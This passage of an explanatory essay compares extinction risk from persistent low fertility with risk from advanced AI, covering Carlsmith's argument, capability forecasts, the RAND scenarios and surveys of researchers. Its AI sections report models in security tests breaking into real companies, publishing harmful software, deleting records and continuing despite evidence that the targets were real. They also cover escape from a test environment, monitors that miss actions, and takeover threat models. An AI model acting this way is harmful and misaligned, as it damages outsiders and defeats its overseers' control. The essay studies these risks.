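They illustrate this with an asteroid that will kill everyone unless somebody pays to deflect it. The cost is the same whether there are 10 billion people to save or 10 million. If 10 billion people could cover it with a tax of 0.1 per cent of their income, 10 million equally rich people would have to spend everything they earned.

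At 500 million people, the same calculation gives a tax of 2 per cent, about what many countries spend on their armed forces. That is much less alarming, unless a smaller population would also be poorer, as Geruso and Spears think it might be. In a large economy people can specialise, and everyone can use a drug or an industrial process that one person invents, at no extra cost to the inventor. A world with a twentieth of the people would have far fewer molecular biologists and might not have produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year. This is hard to test with today's small countries because they buy from and learn from the rest of the world.

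Humanity can survive with a much smaller population than today's. The world had roughly 500 million people in 1500 and far fewer for most of the past 200,000 years, and humanity survived without asteroid defences or modern medicine. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based their upper bound on natural extinction risk on that same period. A future population of 500 million would be much older on average and might have forgotten how to live without machines, but it would know far more than people did in 1500.

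The greater danger would come from human-made threats, which a smaller population could make more or less likely to cause extinction. It would have fewer people to stop an engineered pandemic, but also fewer who could start one. Geruso and Spears leave such threats out of their asteroid example. Without accounting for them, the extra risk from a smaller population is very hard to estimate.

### Does low fertility correct itself?

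Japan's fertility has been below replacement for about fifty years. The most common criticism of the projections is that they extend that experience to the whole world for several centuries. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, calls this futurism dressed up as social science and knows of no hundred-year prediction by an economist that has proved accurate. By 2175, a shrinking population might have far more buildings than it needed, and Karpf thinks people might respond to the extra space by having slightly more children.

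Geruso and Spears cannot be sure that fertility will stay low, but they see no force that pulls it towards two children per woman, since couples choose the size of their own families rather than the population average. Fertility in France has been falling since the 1700s. Their best evidence comes from completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. Among women born since 1950, it has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records and has not since returned to 2 in any of them.

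Zero recoveries in 27 countries is limited evidence about the long run, because the count includes only women who have finished having children and so spans little more than one generation. If each country had an independent 10 per cent chance of recovery in that time, there would still be a 6 per cent chance of seeing no recoveries. The true chance is higher because the countries have been through many of the same social changes. If the world as a whole had the same 10 per cent chance in each generation, a recovery would be 77 per cent likely over the 14 generations it takes to fall from 10 billion people to 500 million at 1.66 births per woman.

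Starting with women born in 1950 also leaves out the baby boom. In the 1930s the total fertility rate fell below replacement in England, Sweden and several other Western countries, then rose well above replacement after the Second World War. The boom lasted only about twenty years and came mostly before the contraceptive pill, so it may be a poor guide to the future. But it shows that fertility can rise again across a whole group of countries without anyone having predicted it.

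Later recoveries have been weaker. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) lists 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5. Much of the rise came from changes in the timing of births. When women postpone having children, the yearly rate falls below the number they will eventually have, and it recovers once the postponement slows.

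### Families that stay large

If some groups keep having many children, they will make up a growing share of the population. For example, a group of one million people might average four children per woman in a world of 10 billion where everyone else averages 1.66. If all the group's children stay in it and have children at the same rate, the group outnumbers everyone else after about 310 years, and the total population never falls below 1.7 billion.

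If half the children leave and adopt their neighbours' habits, only two children per woman stay in the group. That is below replacement, so the group shrinks too. Geruso and Spears think this is closer to what happens. They add that fertility in high-fertility groups is falling, from about six children per woman in the past to perhaps 2.5 now. The Amish of North America are an exception. They still have very large families, keep most of their children in the community and double in number about every twenty years. Geruso and Spears doubt that such a group could stay so cohesive once it had hundreds of millions of members. They cite simulations in which a high-fertility group takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. By the shortcut above, a world with 1.66 children per woman would have about 60 million people by then, which is few enough to worry them but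 far from extinction.

In *Perpetually Declining Population?*, the blogger jefftk (2023) expects natural selection to raise birth rates even if cultural change does not. For most of history a strong sex drive was enough to produce children, so wanting children made little difference to how many a person had. Now that contraception is available, people who strongly want children have more of them than people who don't. If that desire is partly inherited, it should become more common.

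Larger families supply more of the next generation. Geruso and Spears give the example of nine women who have an average of 1.67 children: one has none, two have one, five have two and one has three. Of the 15 children born, the average child comes from a family with 2.07 children. If each daughter had as many children as her mother did, fertility would reach replacement in a single generation.

Women's family sizes only weakly resemble their mothers'. The economist Tom Vogl found that differences between families raise fertility by about 4 per cent on average in populations with fewer than three children per woman. Geruso and Spears consider this too little to prevent depopulation, and over one generation it is. But if fertility gained another 4 per cent in each generation and nothing offset the gains, fertility would rise from 1.66 to 2.07 children per woman in about six generations, and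 the population would stop falling at roughly half its peak.

It is unknown whether the gain would accumulate like this. A colleague of Geruso and Spears argued in an online discussion that it should already be visible somewhere, since some countries have had small families for several generations. jefftk replied that other causes have been pushing fertility down faster and hiding the gain, but conceded that biology may have little influence on family size, or may only lead people to have one child instead of none. Studies of twins and of family size across generations could answer some of these questions long before the population became small.

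### Housing, culture and policy

Children are expensive, and housing is a large part of the cost. One critic suggested that housing would become cheap as the population shrank, so people could afford more children. The critic later withdrew much of the point, because the places with the fewest jobs would probably empty first and homes near good work would stay expensive. Geruso and Spears are sceptical that cost is the main obstacle. Living standards have risen enormously while fertility has fallen. A family today could have as many children as families did in 1990, buy everything those families bought, and have money left over.

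Government support has done little to raise fertility so far. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland spend twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States does. Yet in 2019 Sweden and Denmark had the same fertility rate as the United States, 1.70, while Norway's was 1.53 and Finland's 1.35. Coercion has done great harm without clearly changing the long-run trend. China's fertility had already fallen to nearly 2.5 before the one-child policy began in 1980. This record gives good reason to doubt that a modest subsidy would bring the world back to replacement fertility, but it is weaker evidence about what governments would try after a century of decline.

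Culture could make recovery easier or harder. The demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues have described a "low fertility trap", in which people who grow up among small families come to want small families themselves, and live in societies arranged around them. Voters without children may also care less about schools and childcare. Karpf answers that having few babies now does not stop later generations from having more.

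Spears and colleagues found that if fertility begins to recover from 1.66 children per woman a generation later, the population eventually settles at a level about 19 per cent lower. A recovery that begins in 2125 could stabilise the world population at about 8 billion, while one that begins in 2175 after very low fertility could stabilise it at 2 to 4 billion. An earlier recovery therefore matters to anyone who values a large population, but avoiding extinction requires only that fertility recover at some point in the next several centuries.

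### Gee's extinction debt and Chappell's ranking

Ecologists say a species has an extinction debt when it has lost so much habitat that it will eventually die out, even though it still seems to be thriving. Henry Gee argued in Scientific American that humans may be in this position. They dominate a habitat that covers the whole planet and use between 25 and 40 per cent of the organic matter that its plants produce, and their fertility and economic productivity are now faltering. Gee expects a collapse soon, and in a later book put extinction within 10,000 years.

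The idea of extinction debt comes from a model that the ecologist David Tilman and colleagues published in 1994. In it, the strongest competitors die out first because they spread poorly to new places. Humans are unusually good at spreading. They can also grow more food on the same land, restore damaged habitat and change how many children they have, none of which a species in the model can do. Gee does not calculate how large the debt is or when extinction would follow, so there is little to test.

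Gee also writes that the birth rate in most countries is "now well below the death rate". This confuses a birth rate below replacement level with one below the death rate. Worldwide, births still far exceed deaths. Swanson and Tayman also predict extinction, but sooner than Gee does. Their date assumes the endless fall in fertility described above, so it does not support the ecological argument.

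The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell ranked the risks similarly based on the population projections, calling below-replacement fertility "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around" in a review of Spears and Geruso's book *After the Spike* (2025).

Persistent low fertility is probably the simplest route to extinction, but whether it is the most probable depends on how long low fertility lasts. At 1.66 children per woman, extinction would take 20 centuries. If low fertility has a 90 per cent chance of continuing through each century, given that it has lasted until then, the chance that it lasts all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If the chance per century is 80 per cent, the result is 1 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is one in a million. Raftery and Ševčíková's 90 per cent figure covers only the years up to 2300, so it cannot be used to choose between these assumptions.

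A fair ranking would also count the other risks over the same 2,000 years. A danger with a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each century has an 18 per cent chance of doing so over 20 centuries, and it could happen at any point in that period. Extinction through low fertility could be more probable than this only if low fertility were very persistent and nothing else killed everyone first.

Chappell had a separate doubt about the four-fifths figure, which counts births. Because many people in the past died in infancy, the past makes up a smaller share of human life when measured in years lived. If past people lived 30 years on average and future people live 90, about three-fifths of all human life-years are in the past at a fertility rate of 1.66.

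### Advanced AI and depopulation

Geruso and Spears considered whether technology might make depopulation irrelevant. Artificial wombs and robot nannies might help bear and raise children, or minds without human bodies might live the lives that matter in the distant future. But they warned that depopulation could outpace technological abundance if the number of scientists and engineers shrank first. Chappell likewise allowed that AI might replace the missing people but did not want to risk civilisation on it.

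Critics in online discussions argue that if AI can do research, progress no longer depends on the number of human researchers, and the economic argument for a large population becomes much weaker. Some would also count conscious AI systems as part of the population, but if only those systems remained, humans would still be extinct.

Participants disagree more about whether AI would lead people to have more children. Geruso and Spears's colleague guessed that most childless friends would not press a button that produced a baby at no cost, because pregnancy is not what puts them off. Help that reduced the hours parents spend on childcare seemed more promising. Another participant replied that a few people would press the button dozens of times, which could raise the average.

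Dougan expects AI to make depopulation worse. A shrinking society might ordinarily become poorer, and people might then have more children because they would give up less by doing so. If machines keep life comfortable, people won't have that reason to have more children. Dougan assumes that the machines will remain tools and stop working once the last people are gone.

The slow pace of population decline supports the critics. Even if fertility worldwide dropped to one child per woman as soon as the population peaked, the population would take more than a century to fall to 500 million. At 1.66 children per woman, it would take about four centuries. Depopulation would make humanity vulnerable before AI greatly changed research or family life only if those changes came in the 2200s or later.

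## Arguments and evidence that AI could end humanity

Low fertility would take many centuries to end humanity, and a pandemic would have to reach almost everybody. People who fear extinction by AI think systems more capable than today's could cause it within decades. Their argument depends on a series of premises, and critics disagree about which is weakest.

### The argument in five premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out one of the most detailed versions. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having more power over it. Slightly rearranged, and extended as far as extinction,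 the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will build and deploy AI systems with these properties.
2. Some of the systems will be misaligned.
3. Some of the misaligned systems will gain power over people and resources.
4. People will fail to correct this in time and will permanently lose control.
5. The loss of control will lead to the death of every human.

The step from the second premise to the third relies on what Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no interruptions. A system designed to cure a disease cannot finish the job if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI hating people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this reasoning but stress that whether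 a particular system seeks power depends on how its developers built it and what limits they placed on it.

Carlsmith's own version has six premises and ends with humanity permanently disempowered. Carlsmith counts this as an existential catastrophe and first thought it about 5 per cent likely by 2070, later raising the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The version in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also ends with disempowerment, and neither argument requires everyone to die. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that predicting extinction requires a separate argument for why nobody would survive, since people live in many different places and can adapt.

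Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI smarter than humans would almost certainly lead to human extinction, according to Briefly's summary in *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone*.

### Capability growth and forecasts

Until recently, many people doubted the first premise. In July 2025 a commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, found no sign that language models were still improving at the exponential pace of 2022 and 2023. It added that many researchers did not expect human-level AI to come from systems that learn by predicting the next word.

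Progress since then has undermined this objection. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the leading model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person around 50 minutes about half the time. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach nearly seven hours by December 2026. The leading models now often finish tasks that take a day or more. In 2021, Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2026, single models worked alone on one problem for 10 to 34 hours in security tests.

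A more philosophical objection is that intelligence may not be one quantity that can keep increasing, so "superintelligence" might not mean anything. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply in *AI Survival Stories* that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Carlsmith likewise does not assume that AI will rapidly improve itself or that a single system will dominate the world.

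Forecasts for human-level AI still vary widely. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that systems with the three properties would be feasible by 2070, and the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2038. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) now forecasts that AI will surpass humans at everything in about five years unless people change course. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a better than even chance that "minimal AGI", a system with the mental abilities of a typical person, would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later forecast, with a median of 2040 for full automation, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

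Legg's and Erdil's dates differ partly because they use different definitions, and full automation is a much harder standard than matching a typical person. Both dates fall before the earlier projected peak in world population, around 2056. If either is roughly right, AI will reach human level long before low birth rates could make the human population small.

### Whether capable systems would share human values

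The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the second premise. In a newspaper interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she said she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong.

Defenders of the argument say that an AI system could know what people value without acting on it. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand very well how their testers want them to behave, whatever the systems' own goals are. If developers penalise a system during training for every lie they catch, it may also learn to tell only lies that they won't catch, and it would then look honest in every test.

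Cappelen and colleagues note that humanity could survive if powerful AI were merely indifferent to people, even if it lacked good morals. A system whose only goals concerned abstract mathematics, for example, might leave humanity alone. They doubt that this would last, because companies want systems that do useful work and would replace an indifferent one. Useful work often means helping one group compete against another. Even a system that ignored people would use electricity, land and materials that they need.

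These arguments were largely theoretical when Carlsmith wrote, but there is now some direct evidence of how AI systems behave when a task conflicts with what people would want.

### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model was told to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access. It actually did have internet access because of a configuration error.

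In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in the public repository that programmers use to install most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an email account. The repository removed the software in less than an hour. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted records.

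In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic described three incidents in which AI models attacked real targets. It at first blamed the setup more than the models, which it thought had believed they were in a simulation. It changed its assessment after further experiments. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that it came from real systems. Anthropic judged the models reckless and concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which it called biased reasoning.

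One internal research model did better, stopping its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. But when researchers reran parts of that episode, it usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck.

Other developers and testers have reported similar behaviour. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

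The incidents are good evidence for the second premise. Nobody wanted the models to steal strangers' data, and at least one model continued despite strong signs that it was doing so. The incidents are weaker evidence for the third premise. One model looked for money to get a phone number, which is a small example of instrumental convergence, but it sought both for an exercise that had told it to attack a computer. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies of a model and no attempt to hide what had happened.

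Newer models behaved somewhat better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two successors. The successors did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 also supports Carlsmith's prediction that developers would deploy misaligned systems mainly because those systems would prove so useful in testing. Anthropic trained two versions, one of them with extra exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. It released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and tests showed only a small difference in alignment. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

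### Gaining power and escaping correction

Carlsmith lists several of the many obstacles a misaligned system would face in gaining lasting power. It would have to hack computers protected by the defences of the time, which might include other AI systems. It would also need a great deal of computing power, and a single modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. Laboratories and factories are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual human at something would not necessarily outperform large organisations with good technology.

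The danger from an AI depends as much on what it can access as on how intelligent it is. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, gives the example of the very simple doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. People can make even a simple machine deadly by connecting it to enough weapons. A highly intelligent system could do little without access to money, machines or people.

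The most common reason for optimism is that people would notice trouble and step in. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, one of three popular objections they examine. In a 2020 interview that Carlsmith quotes, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if AI improves gradually, signs of bad goals should appear well before any catastrophe, and developers presumably won't keep building systems that fail in alarming ways. Precedents include nuclear accidents, which greatly slowed the building of reactors in some countries, and human cloning, which scientists have largely refrained from. Cappelen and colleagues add the Hindenburg disaster, after which passenger airships disappeared.

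Carlsmith calls such early failures warning shots and thinks people might well avert catastrophe by trying to correct them, but considers it overoptimistic to rely on them to prompt an adequate response. Developers may fix the behaviour they can see and leave the goals behind it unchanged. More capable systems are also better at predicting what their overseers will detect, so visible failures could become rarer even if alignment has not improved. Some developers might also continue despite the warnings, for profit or because they fear a rival will get ahead. Greenhouse gas emissions have similarly continued, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s.

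Anthropic itself described the 2026 incidents as warning shots, and its response was partly reassuring. It searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious, strengthened its monitoring, and agreed to let METR investigate independently. However, one of the four break-ins took place in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. An existing monitoring system would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When researchers hid the model's written reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, but a system that was trying could presumably avoid detection more effectively.

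The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, it would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The longest a model worked alone in Anthropic's tests was over a day, and someone could have turned the models off at any time.

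Future oversight would have to last much longer than that. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and argue that no safety system run by fallible people could be reliable enough. If oversight had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of lasting a thousand years. A 90 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 19,000. The yearly risk could fall over time if AI helped to make oversight safer. Cappelen and colleagues reply that danger and safety would probably increase at uneven rates, and that one bad period might be enough to cause disaster.

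Several well-known critics question how much attention extinction from AI deserves without disputing the five premises, so their criticisms could be correct even if all five were true. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that whatever a rogue AI might do, a person using AI could do sooner and more easily. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge of investment in AI, and think it more likely that ChatGPT's success produced both the investment and the fear.

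AI could become the largest remaining danger to humanity even if it reduced the others. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what people on each side say about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligent AI would solve threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. But if AI cut the risk from everything else from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, for example, and added 2 per cent of its own, the total would stay the same and AI would account for two-thirds of it.

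### An opponent that can adapt

Carlsmith argues that AI takeover differs from other technological disasters because a power-seeking AI would work to defeat the people trying to contain it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not actively resist the effort. Carlsmith considers pathogens a closer comparison, because natural selection favours those that spread, but they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

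This difference would weaken several of the protections that make extinction by disease unlikely. Epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, but an intelligent opponent could look for survivors. Closing the harbour saved American Samoa in 1918, but it would be little help against an AI that knew where the island was and could reach it. Having many isolated communities would also protect humanity less, because an adversary could go after them one by one.

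Pathogens can adapt, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria show, but they cannot understand the purpose of a quarantine or prepare for a vaccine that scientists are still developing.

An AI would, however, have weaknesses that a virus lacks. A virus needs only a host, while an AI needs electricity, working chips and people or machines to repair them. If it killed the people who ran the power stations before machines could replace them, it would soon stop working. It might also respond to threats or offers. And an AI would need a reason to pursue the last survivors, whereas a natural disease can kill without a motive.

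### The RAND study

In May 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

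Their first scenario was nuclear war. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and there are too few weapons to contaminate all usable farmland.

The second scenario was a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, over a hundred times the minimum viable population of 7,000 used earlier. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

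The third was deliberate warming of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic humanity makes in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Ordinary carbon emissions would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. The researchers accepted deliberate warming as an extinction threat, but were unsure how AI would help bring it about.

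The need for secrecy would be a serious obstacle to the third scenario. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. The RAND scenario would require more than 10,000 times that amount in total. However, those emissions had begun to rise about five years before the scientists reported them, and an AI capable of carrying out the scenario might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

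In every scenario, the AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after humans were gone. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. The models in Anthropic's incidents fell far short of this. They had no goal of killing anyone, did not hide their actions, and ran on computers that people maintained. The incidents are evidence about how AI systems pursue a task, but they provide very little evidence about whether any system could kill eight billion people.

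### Criticism of the study and the last premise

Critics of the RAND study objected that it looked at only three methods and gave no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to them. In their view, the researchers had in effect tried to guess the plans of something much cleverer than they were. The objection is a fair warning against treating the three scenarios as a complete list, but no study could meet it, since nobody can examine a method that nobody has thought of. One reader of the criticism responded that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools.

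The stronger objection was that the study tested the wrong sequence of events. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, with around 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. If an AI could take control after harming a similarly small share of humanity, it would not need to kill 99.99 per cent at once. It could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time, because nobody would be able to stop it.

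This greatly reduces the practical difficulty that RAND emphasised, because isolated survivors are much less of an obstacle to an AI that already controls the world's factories and has centuries to find them. But it doesn't explain why an AI in complete control would kill everyone or let them die. RAND deliberately left motives out, so its findings cannot settle that question.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five groups. In four of them, a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intends to kill, while in the fifth nobody does. The RAND researchers, by contrast, concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

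*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the main argument that AI could cause human extinction unintentionally. It considers an AI that is powerful enough to transform the planet and that people cannot stop. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and food, and most physical states the Earth could be in would not provide them. An AI that reshaped the planet for its own purposes without trying to protect people would therefore probably make it uninhabitable. Humans have driven many species extinct in a similar way, by clearing forests for farmland with no wish to harm the animals that lived there.

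The argument is weak because it relies on a claim about "most" possible AI systems, and developers do not choose among those at random. They train systems on human writing, test them and keep the ones people find useful, so even a misaligned system might retain some concern for human life. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* recognises that the risk depends on how much effort people put into safety, and that nobody has a theory precise enough to calculate it.

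Even a little concern for humans on the part of an AI could be enough to prevent extinction. Chimpanzees have no say in what humans do with the planet, and their numbers have fallen, but people still set aside reserves for them. Cappelen and colleagues consider a future in which AI keeps humanity in something similar. If the minimum viable population is 7,000, an AI could preserve the species by sparing fewer than one person in a million and leaving them a habitable valley. For everyone to die, the AI would have to be unwilling to do even that, or have some reason to eliminate the last people. Almost everyone could still die or lose their freedom under an AI that was willing to do it.

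## Surveys and individual estimates

No experiment can measure the chance that a pandemic or AI will end humanity, so researchers often ask people for their best guess. Most surveys cover only one of the two dangers, but a few sets of estimates cover both, which at least shows how the same people rank them.

### Estimates that cover both disease and AI

The earliest survey was conducted at the 2008 Oxford conference, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie later used its pandemic figures. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' median estimates of the chance that various causes would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The medians were 60, 5 and 0.05 per cent for the largest natural pandemic; 30, 10 and 2 per cent for the largest engineered pandemic; and 10, 5 and 5 per cent for superintelligent AI.

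Participants thought a natural pandemic was much more likely than AI to kill a million people but much less likely to kill everyone. Their identical figures for AI killing a billion people and killing everyone suggest they assumed that an AI able to kill a billion would go on to kill the rest. The survey includes no reasons for this assumption, which the RAND researchers and their critics later argued about.

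Participants also gave a 5 per cent chance, the same as for AI, to extinction from weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Nanotechnology gets far less attention today, so the equal estimates may reflect what futurists discussed in 2008 more than the danger itself. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not report how many people took part.

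In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact" within a hundred years, meaning the end of all human life or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates lists their figures as 0.0001 per cent for a global pandemic and 0 to 10 per cent for AI. The range for AI is so wide that it is barely an estimate. Armstrong had been less cautious in an interview the year before. He first put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at a third, then gave 40 per cent for AI in general and a half if the AI was truly superintelligent. He added that the number "fluctuates a lot".

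Aird's database also lists 0.0001 per cent for synthetic biology, which covers engineered pathogens. This may be a copying error, since most people who estimate both risks consider engineered pathogens far more dangerous than natural ones.

Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) is the best known of these rankings. It gives the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years as 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. It puts nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and the total from all causes at 1 in 6.

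James Fodor, whose five-step estimate put the risk from engineered pandemics at two in a million, also disputed Ord's figure for AI. He put the risk at 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, counting only one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Estimate | Outcome and period | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom (medians) | Extinction before 2100 | 0.05% | 2% | 5% |
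| Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0.0001% | 0.0001% (doubtful) | 0–10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.01% | 3% | 10% |
| Fodor | Extinction (pandemic) or existential catastrophe (AI) within 100 years | No estimate | 0.0002% | 0.05% |

Fodor thought the dangers from AI and disease were both much smaller than Ord did, but still ranked AI higher. Only Pamlin and Armstrong's range leaves room for AI to rank below disease. These estimates are evidence against the claim that disease is more likely to cause extinction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because not all of them are for extinction alone. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI includes futures in which AI leaves people alive but permanently powerless. A pandemic cannot take power from people in this way, so the broader definition raises the figure for AI more than the figure for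 disease.

Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Within that range, the risk from AI could be as low as 1 in 30 and the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10, which would reverse their order. Extinction from a natural pandemic would still be far less likely than from either.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary by Aird, found even a factor-of-three margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. A reader replied that the margin follows from rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2, so "within a factor of three" means the same as "the right order of magnitude". This explains where the factor of three comes from, but not how anybody could know the order of magnitude.

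Aird also could not tell what Ord meant by "unaligned AI". Ord mainly describes a system that seizes control to pursue its own goals. But AI could also cause a catastrophe by making a mistake while trying to follow instructions, by serving a malicious person, or by destabilising the balance between nuclear powers. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate leaves these out, the total risk from AI is higher than the table shows.

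### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The largest of these surveys, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), took place in October 2023. The researchers emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) responded.

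Nearly all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad one. Each person also received one of three more specific questions, chosen at random.

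| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome (e.g. human extinction), assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
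| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second and third rows cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of the ways combined, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Respondents received their questions at random, so the wording most likely caused the difference. Mentioning a loss of control probably gave people a specific scenario to imagine, and vivid scenarios tend to seem more probable.

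On the second question, the median answer was 5 per cent, but enough researchers gave very high answers to raise the mean to 16.2 per cent. Summaries of the same answers can therefore differ threefold depending on which figure they report.

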